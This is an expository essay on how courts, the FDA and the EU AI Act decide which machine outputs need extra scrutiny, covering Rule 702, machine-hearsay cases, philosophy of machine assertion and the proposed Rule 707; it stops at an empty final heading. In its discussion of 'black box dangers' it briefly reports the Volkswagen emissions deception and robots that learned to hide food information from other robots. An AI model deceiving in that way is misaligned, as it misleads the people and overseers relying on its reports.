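# Where to draw the line between mere instruments and judgment-bearing AI in oversight regimes

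## Why oversight regimes sort machine outputs

Courts, medical device regulators and, more recently, lawmakers working on artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how far people may rely on a machine's output. In one police investigation, a laboratory scale might give the weight of a bag of powder as 12.4 grams, and a face recognition program might return the name of a man whose licence photograph matches a still from a shop's security camera. Both results may come before the same judge. Hardly anyone would want a hearing about the scale, but many people would want someone to examine the face match closely before it helped to convict anyone.

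Scales go wrong too, but an agreed procedure settles what a correct weight is, and anyone who doubts the reading can put the bag on a second scale. The face recognition program turns each face into a string of numbers, computes how close the two strings are, and reports a match when the closeness passes a threshold chosen by a person. Like all software, it follows a fixed procedure, but there is no general agreement that passing the threshold means the two faces belong to one man. The scale's output is an instrument reading, meaning one that reports a measured quantity or the result of a fixed, agreed procedure. The match is a judgment-bearing output, meaning one that selects, evaluates or concludes something that its inputs and an agreed rule do not settle.

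Legal systems accept most machine outputs on ordinary terms and reserve heightened scrutiny, meaning extra examination before or during use, for some. They sort outputs because a court would never reach a verdict if it held a hearing on every clock, scale and thermometer, but would eventually convict someone on a faulty printout if it accepted them all without question.

### What the extra scrutiny consists of

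American evidence law developed its version of this sorting for human witnesses. A lay witness reports what she saw or heard. Counsel Stack's *Rule 701*, a copy of the federal rule on lay opinions, limits her to opinions rationally based on her own perception. An expert witness may use specialized knowledge to draw conclusions that the jury could not draw alone. The official committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) adopt the distinction from a Tennessee case, State v. Brown, that lay testimony comes from reasoning "familiar in everyday life", while expert testimony comes from reasoning that only specialists can master. A lay witness with some experience can testify that a substance looked like blood, but she would have to qualify as an expert to testify that bruising around the eyes points to skull trauma.

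Federal Rule of Evidence 702 then puts four requirements on the expert's testimony. The party that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) the principles and methods behind it are reliable;
- (d) the expert applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

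The trial judge checks these points before the jury relies on the testimony, a role that lawyers call gatekeeping. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court gave judges a list of factors for assessing scientific experts: whether anyone can test or has tested the technique, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the scientific community generally accepts it. No single factor is decisive. Six years later, in Kumho Tire v. Carmichael, the Court extended gatekeeping to experts of every kind.

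The party only has to show that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. When the committee reviewed the case law in 2000, it found that judges rejected experts only in exceptional cases. Judges also sort within the category of expert testimony, since they may skip separate reliability proceedings when the expert's method can properly be taken for granted.

An expert whom the judge allows to testify still faces cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions her in front of the jury and tries to expose errors, gaps and bias. Cross-examination also explains the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a witness repeats in court to prove that it is true, such as "my neighbour told me he saw the defendant do it". Courts generally exclude such statements, with many exceptions, because the person who made them isn't there to be cross-examined.

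If an expert relies on a facial recognition match, Rule 702 applies to the expert, and the judge can examine the program along with the rest of the expert's method. But the prosecution might call only the detective, and Rule 702 does not clearly cover a witness who, in an example Judge Furman (2026) gives in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, merely "pressed the button" and cannot explain the system. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes further in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), arguing that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The hearsay rule does not stop this testimony because it applies to what another person said. Bellin would extend the rule to AI, but Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination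 and no lawyer can cross-examine a program.

Medical device law regulates the product, mostly before it is used on a patient. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class go on sale without premarket review. For a typical device in the middle class, the maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, meaning roughly that it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. A device in the highest class generally needs full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, often from clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device that carry low or moderate risk but have no equivalent on the market follow a separate route. Even a clinical thermometer is a device under this law. So is much diagnostic software,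 although Congress excluded certain decision support programs from the definition in 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains.

The European Union's AI Act covers much more than medicine. Apart from the uses it bans, it places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives as examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people for credit, and remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among the duties that this year's amendments left unchanged. The maker must look for foreseeable harms throughout the system's life and reduce them, check the training and test data for gaps and bias, and design the system so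 that a person can understand its output and override or stop it. The Act also sets requirements for documentation, logging, accuracy and security. Before sale, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements, which the maker may carry out itself for some systems. Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the Act.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. A maker that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, but by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared. Until more appear,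 makers have little official detail on how to meet the duties.

A court examines one output in one case after the event, when the program may already have misidentified other people who never came to trial. Reviews under FDA rules and the AI Act assess the product before it has produced most of its outputs. Testing at that stage can show how often the product errs, but not whether a particular match is an error.

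### The trigger and the duties it brings

Every regime of this kind has a trigger, which is the test for whether heightened scrutiny applies, and duties, which are what somebody has to do once it applies. People arguing about AI regulation often conflate the two.

The AI Act separates the trigger for regulation from the duties that follow. In its chapter on high-risk systems, one section contains the classification rules, and the next two contain the requirements for the systems and the obligations of the firms that make and use them. Under the classification rules, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside assessor to check. It is also high-risk if its use appears on a list in an annex to the Act, subject to some exemptions. Rule 702 puts the trigger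 and the duties in a single sentence. The trigger is that a witness testifies as an expert, and the duties are requirements (a) to (d). Device law uses a statutory definition of "device" as its first trigger, then uses the risk class to determine how heavy the review will be.

Keeping the parts separate helps when a rule seems too burdensome or too weak. Someone who thinks the AI Act costs small firms too much could ask for a shorter list of high-risk uses, or for lighter duties on the same list. A shorter list would free some systems from scrutiny entirely, while lighter duties would keep all of them under less scrutiny. When a duty is light, its trigger can also be much wider. The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, which Mills reports took effect in August 2026, costs a firm little, so applying it to harmless chatbots as well does little harm.

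It also matters who applies the trigger. In court the judge does, usually after the other side objects. Under the AI Act, the maker of a system on the list first decides whether it is high-risk. A maker that considers its system not high-risk must document that assessment before sale and give the document to a national authority on request. This self-classification leaves the first decision to a party that saves money if it decides the system is not high-risk.

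### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

An oversight trigger can be over-inclusive, catching harmless tools, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Federal rulemakers have faced both problems. When Furman's committee invited comments on a proposed Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence, most commentators thought the term overbroad. A trigger designed around human experts, by contrast, misses ChatGPT's conclusion when an officer repeats it, because no expert is testifying.

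Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose, for example, a regulator faces 1,000 tools, of which 50 would cause serious harm if nobody reviewed them. Trigger A is broad and trigger B is narrow. The last row shows what happens if the regulator reviews everything.

| Trigger | Total reviews | Harmful tools caught | Harmful tools missed | Harmless tools caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
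| A | 445 | 45 | 5 | 400 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 |

If a review always prevents the harm, every review costs *c*, and every harm costs *h*, then the total cost is 445*c* + 5*h* under A and 90*c* + 20*h* under B. A requires 355 more reviews and prevents 15 more harms, so it is the better trigger only if 15*h* exceeds 355*c*, which means that a harm costs more than about 24 times as much as a review.

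Widening the trigger increases the number of reviews needed to prevent each additional harm. B needs 3 reviews for each harm it prevents. Moving from B to A takes about 24 for each further harm, and moving from A to reviewing everything takes 111. Whether 24 reviews are worthwhile depends on what a review involves and how serious the harm is. If a review takes an afternoon in court and the harm is a wrongful conviction, 24 afternoons seem worthwhile. If a review requires a clinical trial and the harm is a month's delay in treatment, B may well be the better choice. A court and a device regulator can therefore reasonably rank the same two triggers differently.

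This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that review prevents the harm. If review works only half the time, A prevents 7.5 more harms than B for the same 355 extra reviews, and the break-even point doubles to about 47. If review is a formality, a wider trigger prevents no additional harm. The burden of a review also includes delay as well as the reviewer's time, because some of the 400 harmless tools that A holds up would have been useful in the meantime.

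### Seven candidate tests

A real regulator does not know in advance which 50 tools are harmful, so the trigger for oversight has to depend on a feature that people can observe beforehand. Courts, legislators and scholars have used or proposed seven such features.

1. The first is whether the machine makes a claim, as a person does in asserting that something is so, or only reports a reading.
2. The human-counterfactual test considers how the law would treat the output if a person had said it, and in particular whether that person would have to qualify as an expert.
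3. Some rules exempt tools that are simple or familiar, such as the "simple scientific instruments" in the August 2025 draft of Rule 707, which *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes.
4. A test of discretion turns on how much room the system has to choose among outputs that its instructions and inputs leave open.
5. Material influence is a matter of how far the output affects the substance of a human decision, and so its result.
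6. Reviewability depends on whether the user can, in practice, examine the basis of the output and reach an independent view.
7. The last test goes by how much harm a wrong output can do.

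## Does the machine report a reading or make a claim?

Someone who wants to know the temperature outside can look at a thermometer or ask a neighbour who has just come in. The usual account gives different reasons for believing each. The thermometer's mercury rises and falls with the air temperature, whether or not anybody is looking. When the neighbour says it is freezing, she takes responsibility for that being true, and the listener can ask how she knows and blame her if she made it up.

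Philosophers use "testimony" to mean learning from what another person says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists, as one of the main questions, whether testimony justifies belief in its own right or reduces to a mixture of perception, memory and inference. If it reduces, then believing a neighbour who tells you the temperature means inferring it from her good record, somewhat as you would with a thermometer.

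The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued in 2006 that knowledge from instruments and knowledge from speakers are closely related, because both rest on reliability. An instrument gives us knowledge when its construction and position make a false indication unlikely, and a speaker gives us knowledge on much the same terms. In a passage that the law professor Andrea Roth quotes in *Machine Testimony* (2017), Sosa points out that even a thermometer has to be suitably placed to measure the temperature around it.

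One objection to Sosa is that people take attitudes towards speakers that make no sense towards instruments. A traveller who misses a train because a friend lied about the time may feel betrayed, but it would be incoherent to feel betrayed by a station clock. If trust that can be betrayed is part of the reason for believing a speaker, reliability can't be the only reason. The objection has some force in a courtroom, where the oath and the threat of a perjury charge work only on someone who can vouch for what they say.

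Whether a machine can vouch for anything is also in dispute. The standard view in epistemology is that only humans can testify. Freiman and Miller (2018), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss a middle position called quasi-testimony, which holds that devices differ from people but can still assert things under some conditions. Two of the differences they list quickly became outdated. They describe machine assertion as never playful or imaginative, and as scripted in advance for a particular context, but a current chatbot can explain tax law and write limericks in the same conversation.

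Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for an AI system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing something, and the people who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training, learning to continue text, fails the first condition. In court the second seems more important, because a chatbot, unlike a witness who risks prison for lying, faces no penalty. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions but also find the objections weighty. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, traces the dispute to rival definitions of assertion, which chatbot output meets to different degrees. If that is right, lawmakers who want assertion to trigger oversight will have to choose a definition themselves.

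### Laboratory data and the missing person

American judges mostly avoided this debate because hearsay requires a statement, which the Federal Rules of Evidence define as a *person's* assertion. Machine output that contains no person's assertion is therefore not hearsay.

The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court decision, illustrates the reasoning. After a police officer stopped Dwonne Washington's car and smelled the drug PCP, laboratory technicians ran a sample of his blood through a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its components. The instruments printed some 20 pages of data and graphs. The laboratory's director, who had neither seen the blood nor run the tests, testified from the printouts that the blood contained alcohol and PCP. Washington argued that the data were really the technicians' statements, and that the technicians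 therefore had to appear under the Constitution's Confrontation Clause, which entitles criminal defendants to face the witnesses against them.

Two of the three judges disagreed. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP, and a technician under cross-examination could only have pointed to the printout. The "statement" therefore came from the machine, which is not a person. The majority treated doubts about calibration, or about whose blood it was, as questions of authentication, which requires a party to show that its evidence is what the party says it is. Washington had not raised those doubts.

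Judge Michael dissented, noting that a technician has to calibrate the instrument, draw off the right amount of blood, load it without contaminating it, monitor the test, and then review, annotate and sign the results. He would have attributed to a machine alone only what it produces without human help, such as the transmission details that a fax machine adds to a page. Michael also cited a West Virginia forensic scientist who falsified hundreds of tests between 1979 and 1989. These are good reasons to question technicians, but they don't make the technicians the source of the PCP finding. The majority accepted that a defendant could summon technicians to explain how they had set up the machine.

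A few months later another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Moon*, followed *Washington* and drew a line close to the one between instrument readings and judgment-bearing outputs. A government chemist's report contained readings from two instruments and the chemist's conclusion from them that the substance was cocaine. The court held that only the conclusion was a statement by a witness. In the same way, it said, a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes is testimony, even though the sugar and insulin levels it is inferred from are data.

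In that case a machine produced the data and a person drew the conclusion, so it made no difference whether the judges sorted by author or by content. But when software prints "cocaine" or "diabetes" by itself, sorting by content would group its conclusion with the chemist's, while sorting by author would group it with the readings because no person drew it.

The Fourth Circuit's majority was considering information produced mainly by measurement or calculation using well-accepted techniques, which describes a chromatograph's output better than a chatbot's. But the rule from the case is not limited to that kind of information. In *United States v. Otis Drayton, Jr* (2015), the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar objection by repeating that "nothing said by a machine is hearsay". California law also requires a human speaker for hearsay, and Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California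 courts* observes that AI output often escapes the hearsay objection entirely as a result.

Whether a statement comes from a human analyst has meanwhile become more important. As Furman reports, the Supreme Court held in Smith v. Arizona (2024) that an expert violates the defendant's right to confrontation by disclosing an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury, even if the stated purpose is only to explain the expert's opinion. Under the reasoning in Washington, a prosecutor avoids that problem by replacing the analyst with software.

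### Who put the tack on the map?

Border Patrol agents arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado in a remote spot near the Mexican border on a dark night in January 2003. Charged with illegal re-entry, he argued that the agents had strayed across the border and arrested him in Mexico. Prosecutors offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack just north of the border, labelled with coordinates that matched those an agent had recorded that night on a handheld GPS device.

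In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a Google Earth image with a tack labeled with coordinates. It held that the image alone, like a photograph, asserts nothing, but that the tack asserts that the marked spot has those coordinates. If a person placed the tack and typed its label, it was "classic hearsay". If a person typed in the coordinates and the program placed the tack, the program made the assertion and the hearsay rule did not apply. No witness had explained which had happened, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves. They got an identical tack and concluded that the software had placed the one shown at trial.

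The judges' experiment showed that the tack was where Google Earth would put it, but an agent could have placed it on the same spot by hand. The jury would then have seen the same image, the tack would have been just as accurate, and the experiment would have had the same result, but the tack would have been hearsay. If a software fault had instead put the tack a mile too far north, it would have been wrong about the only thing in dispute and still not hearsay. *Case o' The Week* (2015), a blog post about the decision, shows readers two tacks on one map, one placed by Google's software and one by a deliberately untruthful person, and asks whether they can tell which is which.

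The judges did care about accuracy. They wrote that if the defence objected on authentication grounds, the prosecution would have to show that Google Earth was reliable, perhaps by calling a Google Earth programmer or someone who regularly worked with the program. But the defence objected only on hearsay grounds, so the prosecution didn't have to show this. Authentication is also usually easy, because the party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims.

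The courts' version of the test would trigger heightened scrutiny for far too few outputs, since it exempts every machine output, however doubtful, as long as no person is the source. A few judges have ruled the other way. Roth cites a 2008 Delaware decision that excluded Mapquest's driving estimates as hearsay. That result is hard to defend if the aim is to identify the outputs that most need examining.

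### Believing a machine

Roth begins with the same tack, but she asks whether the jury has to believe the machine. Lawyers worry about hearsay because an absent speaker may have lied, spoken ambiguously, misremembered or misperceived. A machine doesn't forget as a person does, but Roth finds rough counterparts to the other three problems and calls them "black box dangers".

Some machines give false reports by design, as when Volkswagen engineers programmed diesel cars to report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A system that learns can also come to deceive without anyone intending it. In one experiment, robots learned to suppress information that would have led other robots to a valuable source of food.

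A machine can also be inarticulate, meaning that its report misleads people even though its analysis is sound. Roth imagines an eyewitness who claims to be "damn sure" about a face in a line-up, meaning 80 percent sure, while the jury assumes 99 percent. A program that reports the "most likely" cause of a death leaves the same gap between what it computed and what people understand. Operators can also cause the problem, for example by placing a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct, where it correctly measures the air around it but misleads people about the temperature of the room.

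Analytical error is the largest category. Programmers make coding mistakes and doubtful assumptions. A breath-testing machine, for example, estimates blood alcohol from breath alcohol using a fixed ratio, though some defence experts say the true ratio varies appreciably from person to person. If the operator tests a suspect too soon after the suspect has vomited, the machine may count alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from deep in the lungs. Machine learning adds other sources of error. A program trained on 300 street encounters labelled by police might pick up the rule that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal.

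Roth rejects the argument, made by some defendants, that the programmer is the real speaker and has to testify. She argues that designing a machine to observe events is not the same as observing them, and that programmers often cannot predict what complex software will do. She compares the programmer to an expert witness's doctoral adviser, who helped form the expert's opinions but doesn't have to come to court whenever the expert gives one. She also thinks a machine's credibility can matter even if the machine can't think. In her view, whether to test it depends on whether testing helps courts get the facts right.

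Much machine evidence doesn't depend on the machine's credibility. If an email says that John ran the red light, its writer made the claim and the software only transmitted it. A microscope helps an examiner to see, but the examiner makes the claim. If a printout is offered only to prove that the printer had ink, it doesn't matter whether the printed text is true. A machine's complexity doesn't determine whether its credibility matters, so an opaque program can fall outside Roth's category while a pendulum clock, offered to prove the time, falls inside it.

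A category that contains both clocks and DNA software is far too broad to trigger oversight by itself, and Roth does not use it that way. For each type of machine, she would also consider how likely the dangers are, whether jurors would underrate them, and what burdens exclusion or further information would impose. Roth's *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* explains that jurors may well underrate the dangers because algorithmic tools look objective and secrecy hides their errors.

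Her safeguards cover the whole life of a machine:

- At the design stage, lawmakers could require software testing and set protocols for input and operation, as they already do for breath tests.
- Before trial, the other side could run the program with different inputs, see its earlier outputs and, where necessary, read its source code.
- A judge deciding whether to admit expert-like output would examine the software as well as the scientific method behind it, and would count software engineers among the relevant scientific community.
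- At trial, lawyers could attack the output with evidence of inconsistent results or of bias in the people who built the machine. In some cases the designer or operator would have to testify.
- Judges could warn jurors about machines they tend to misjudge, and require corroboration where a machine is risky or its result falls within a margin of error.

Running a program again with one input changed partly serves the purpose of cross-examination, since it shows what the answer depends on. In the *Stanford Law Review*, Welton (2024) works out which forms of confrontation would be meaningful for machines with different characteristics, in response to the judicial view that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical.

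Roth stops short of a hearsay-style ban, for three reasons. The hearsay rule depends on the oath, physical confrontation and cross-examination, none of which transfers easily to a machine. Courts turned to machines largely because human witnesses are fallible, so broadly excluding machine evidence would lose much of the benefit. And the rule is unpopular even when applied to people, because it excludes much relevant evidence and many of its exceptions rest on tradition rather than evidence.

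### Bellin's proposal

Jeffrey Bellin would extend the hearsay rule to AI statements. His abstract, reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, treats existing rules as adequate for expert witnesses and forgeries, but not for lay witnesses who repeat AI output, such as an officer who testifies to what ChatGPT concluded. Evidence law long ago addressed the same problem for witnesses who repeat the statements of other people, whom Bellin calls the most complex machines of all. He expects the hearsay framework to still admit the AI evidence that deserves to be heard.

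The objection from Furman's committee, that nobody can cross-examine a program, is weaker than it looks, because the inability to cross-examine a dead person is a reason to treat his statements as hearsay. The objection is stronger when applied to what happens after exclusion. Excluding a living speaker's statement pushes the party to bring her to court, but no party can call ChatGPT to the stand, so its statements would have to be admitted almost entirely through the hearsay exceptions.

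Many hearsay exceptions depend on how people behave. Courts admit a cry of alarm partly because a startled person has little time to invent a story, and they admit some damaging confessions because people seldom make them falsely. Neither reason applies to a language model. The residual exception, which admits statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, fits AI better. But a judge applying it would probably ask how the system performed in testing and whether it suits the case at hand, which is close to the reliability inquiry that Rule 702 requires for experts.

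The committee prefers to take up that inquiry directly, through its proposed Rule 707. But in its draft note it borrows from hearsay law, suggesting that an opponent might undermine an AI conclusion by showing prior inconsistencies, much as Rule 806 allows for an absent human speaker. The committee concedes that the inability to cross-examine remains a concern, and recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

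### A chatbot, a GPS position and a spreadsheet

Newkirk (2025), in *Can Algorithms Be Declarants?*, imagines a chatbot that gives a user the filing deadline for a personal injury claim. Under current federal law the answer isn't hearsay, because no person gave it. Under Bellin's rule, whether it is hearsay would depend on why the user offers it in court. If she wants to prove what the deadline was, the answer is hearsay, and excluding it seems right, since the chatbot may have mixed up two states' laws and the judge can read the statute. If she only wants to explain why she filed late, it doesn't matter whether the answer was true, and the hearsay rule wouldn't exclude it even if a lawyer had given it.

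A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites and calculates its position from those times. The result is an instrument reading, but by the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about the tack it is also an assertion that the device is at a certain place. Bellin's rule would therefore cover it if the receiver counted as AI. The committee's latest draft uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A basic receiver probably doesn't meet that definition. A phone that fills gaps in the signal by predicting where its owner has walked may well meet it, though both show the user the same dot on a map. The draft would also exempt facts that a judge can accept without proof. The committee's reporter, the professor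 who drafts its rules, gave distances from Google Maps as an example.

The spreadsheet looks like the easiest case. If a bookkeeper types in 40 payments, each figure is the bookkeeper's out-of-court claim, and hearsay law already applies to it. The total is simple addition that a juror could check by hand, provided the formula includes every row. There is no reason for a rule about statements by AI to cover the spreadsheet.

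But suppose the bookkeeper asks an AI assistant built into the spreadsheet to total the *suspicious* payments. The assistant has to decide which payments count as suspicious, and neither the figures nor any agreed rule determines that. The total is therefore a judgment-bearing output, although the cell shows only a dollar amount. To apply Bellin's rule, a judge would have to find out how the assistant arrived at the amount, and a witness who only read it off the screen may not know.

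## Would it be expert testimony if a person said it?

An accountant has to qualify as an expert before she can tell a jury which of a firm's payments look suspicious. The judge can find out what signs of fraud she looked for and how often those signs turn up in honest books. A witness who reads the total of the suspicious payments off an AI assistant's screen may not know what signs the assistant looked for or how common they are in honest books, and current law may not require the witness to know.

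A judge would apply the human-counterfactual test to both totals by imagining a person giving the machine's output as testimony. If that person would have to qualify as an expert, the output must meet the standard for expert testimony. If a lay witness could have said it, the output is admitted under the ordinary rules.

Judge Furman's committee, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, drafts amendments to the federal evidence rules. Its proposed Rule 707 applies when this test is met. No court applies the rule, and it may never take effect. But the committee has written it twice, and most of the changes in the second draft concern cases where the test works badly or leaves the answer open.

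### How a conclusion gets in without an expert

*Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a review of the proposal by the law firm Proskauer, reports that one of the committee's examples is a malpractice suit in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The patient's lawyer could call a radiologist who relied on the report, and Rule 702 would then apply to the software as part of the radiologist's method.

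The lawyer could also leave out the radiologist and call the technician who loaded the scan and printed the report. The technician only describes what came out of the printer, which is lay testimony, and the report isn't hearsay because no person made it. A third route needs no witness, because Rule 902(13) allows a party to authenticate computer output with a written certificate from a qualified person. The certificate covers the report's origin but not the reliability of its diagnosis.

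One way to authenticate a machine's output is to show that the process "produces an accurate result", but the standard of proof is lower than under Rule 702. Suppose a judge hears all the evidence about the diagnostic program and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is reliable. Under Rule 702 she must exclude the conclusion, because the party has to show that the program is more likely than not to be reliable. Under the authentication standard she must admit it if a reasonable jury could find the program reliable. The same conclusion is therefore easier to admit when the party offers it without the only person who could have defended it.

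The committee considered closing this gap by amending Rule 702. Furman reports that it decided against this because the rule had changed as recently as 2023 and because a passage about machines would fit awkwardly in a rule that applies to every kind of expert.

### The argument from human experts

The reasoning behind the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An unexamined conclusion is dangerous because of the kind of inference behind it, whoever or whatever draws the inference.
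2. Evidence law already sorts human inferences by kind. It leaves everyday reasoning to lay witnesses and puts specialist reasoning through a reliability check.
3. The same sorting should therefore decide which machine conclusions go through the check.

The second premise is a fair description of the law, although judges disagree about borderline cases. The first is more doubtful. Jurors can weigh a lay witness's reasoning because they reason the same way. Most have recognised a friend across a street, and most have mistaken a stranger for someone they knew. They therefore have some idea of how far to trust a witness who says they recognised a robber, and they know that darkness and distance make a mistake more likely.

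That experience is little help when a program does the same everyday task by a method people don't use. The program's errors are unfamiliar, so a juror doesn't know whether it does worse with a ten-year-old photograph, a face seen from above, or women.

The committee's draft note to the rule avoids this difficulty with a narrower argument, that a party should not be able to evade Rule 702 by offering AI output directly or through a lay witness. This argument applies whenever the party could have called an expert, as in the malpractice suit, regardless of how machines reason. It therefore offers no guidance about output that no human expert would have given.

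### Two drafts of one rule

On 2 May 2025, after about two years of study, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish a first version for comment. Proskauer records that the one vote against came from the Department of Justice. The committee that oversees all the federal rules approved publication in June, and the public could comment from August until 16 February 2026. Furman's committee wanted comments partly to find out whether any rule was necessary, and it did not treat publication as a sign that the rule would go ahead.

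Comments on the rule for machine evidence were mixed. Some commentators wanted the party offering the evidence to give notice. Some wanted the rule to have its own requirements instead of borrowing those of Rule 702, although AI evidence would then face different standards depending on whether an expert testified. Commentators also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to lay the foundation, meaning the preliminary proof that evidence is fit for the jury. Those against a strict requirement thought unbiased validation tests might replace the expert, or that AI might one day validate itself.

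Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth proposed replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". Her phrase comes close to separating judgment-bearing outputs from instrument readings. The committee's May 2026 redraft instead used "artificial intelligence", which specifies a type of machine rather than a type of output.

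| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Trigger | No expert witness, and Rule 702 would apply if a witness said it | The same |
| Standard | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four, written out |
| Expert foundation | Not specified | Ordinarily required |
| Notice to the other side | Not specified | Reasonable notice |
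| Exempt | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof |

The counterfactual itself survived the redraft almost word for word.

### What a party would have to prove

Under the May 2026 text, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof. The committee's draft note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate as examples, but the committee expects that a party ordinarily could not meet the standard without an expert.

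For the diagnostic report, the judge would probably begin with the training data, including whether it had enough patients like the plaintiff. She would ask whether anyone had validated the program in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer had tested it. She would also check what records the system keeps, whether someone could reproduce the output, and whether the doctor's lawyers had received roughly the information a human expert would have had to disclose.

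The similarity of circumstances matters more than it may seem. Suppose that in validation the program flags 90 percent of scans that contain a tumour and 5 percent of scans that don't. A hospital runs it on 10,000 old scans that radiologists passed as clear, of which 50 contain a tumour. The program flags 45 of those 50 and about 498 of the other 9,950, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct. Now suppose the 10,000 scans instead come from patients who were later found to have cancer, and half already contain a tumour. The program flags 4,500 of those 5,000 scans and 250 of the rest, so about 95 percent of its flags are correct. A party could truthfully quote the same error rates in both situations. A judge who accepted "a low rate of error" without finding out which patients the case resembled could be badly misled.

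Under the draft note, if nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The committee compares such a system to a witness who relies on long experience but must still explain how that experience leads to the conclusion. The party offering the evidence may overcome this problem if an expert describes how the machine was trained and validation studies show a low error rate. Much current AI learns its behaviour from data, and its makers can seldom fully explain an individual result, so judges might well use this exception more often than the rule.

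Notice would have to come early enough for the other side to have a fair opportunity to respond, but the committee set no fixed number of days. Without notice, the doctor's lawyers might first hear of the diagnostic report during testimony, too late to hire someone to run the program on other scans.

A party could use an expert to satisfy the judge at a pretrial hearing and then offer the output to the jury without calling the expert at trial. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants, asked the committee in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to consider whether evidence that clears the threshold can be meaningfully tested at trial with no sponsoring expert to cross-examine. The redraft provides only partial substitutes, such as contrary data and a warning to the jury. Requiring the foundation expert to testify at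 trial as well would resolve this concern but make the trial longer and more expensive.

### Would the rule make matters worse?

The Washington Legal Foundation, a public-interest law firm that favours free enterprise and limited government, supported the committee's aims but opposed its text. Its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the August version would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics shared the concern that a rule for machine conclusions offered without an expert would make it easier to do without one.

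Roth answered in a comment letter that "the status quo already allows this". She seems to be right, or nearly so, about the present law. A judge can exclude evidence whose unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but nothing requires the judge to find the program reliable first. But the critics' concern is partly about how lawyers behave. A lawyer who had never thought of offering a diagnostic report without a radiologist might try it after reading a rule that explains how. The redraft partly addresses this concern by making an expert the ordinary requirement, and the committee added to its note that it does not intend to encourage parties to choose AI over live experts.

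A few commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet. One witness in the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026) had found no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

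These two positions are compatible, since generative AI is only one kind of AI and face recognition is another. The absence of reported cases is also weak evidence, because judges write opinions when lawyers object, and a lawyer with no notice and no rule to cite has little reason to object. The committee faces a similar difficulty with deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings or images). Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a deepfake challenge, but Brinsa (2026) points out in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that such a survey misses fakes that nobody questioned.

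The Department of Justice has more at stake than most commentators, because prosecutors offer a lot of machine evidence and would have to pay for the experts. At the May 2026 meeting, its representative argued that existing rules can handle deepfakes and that the committee's separate draft on deepfakes was not ready to publish. A defendant whose best evidence is an AI analysis of a blurred video would also need an expert, and is less likely than the prosecution to be able to afford one.

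### Where the rule stands

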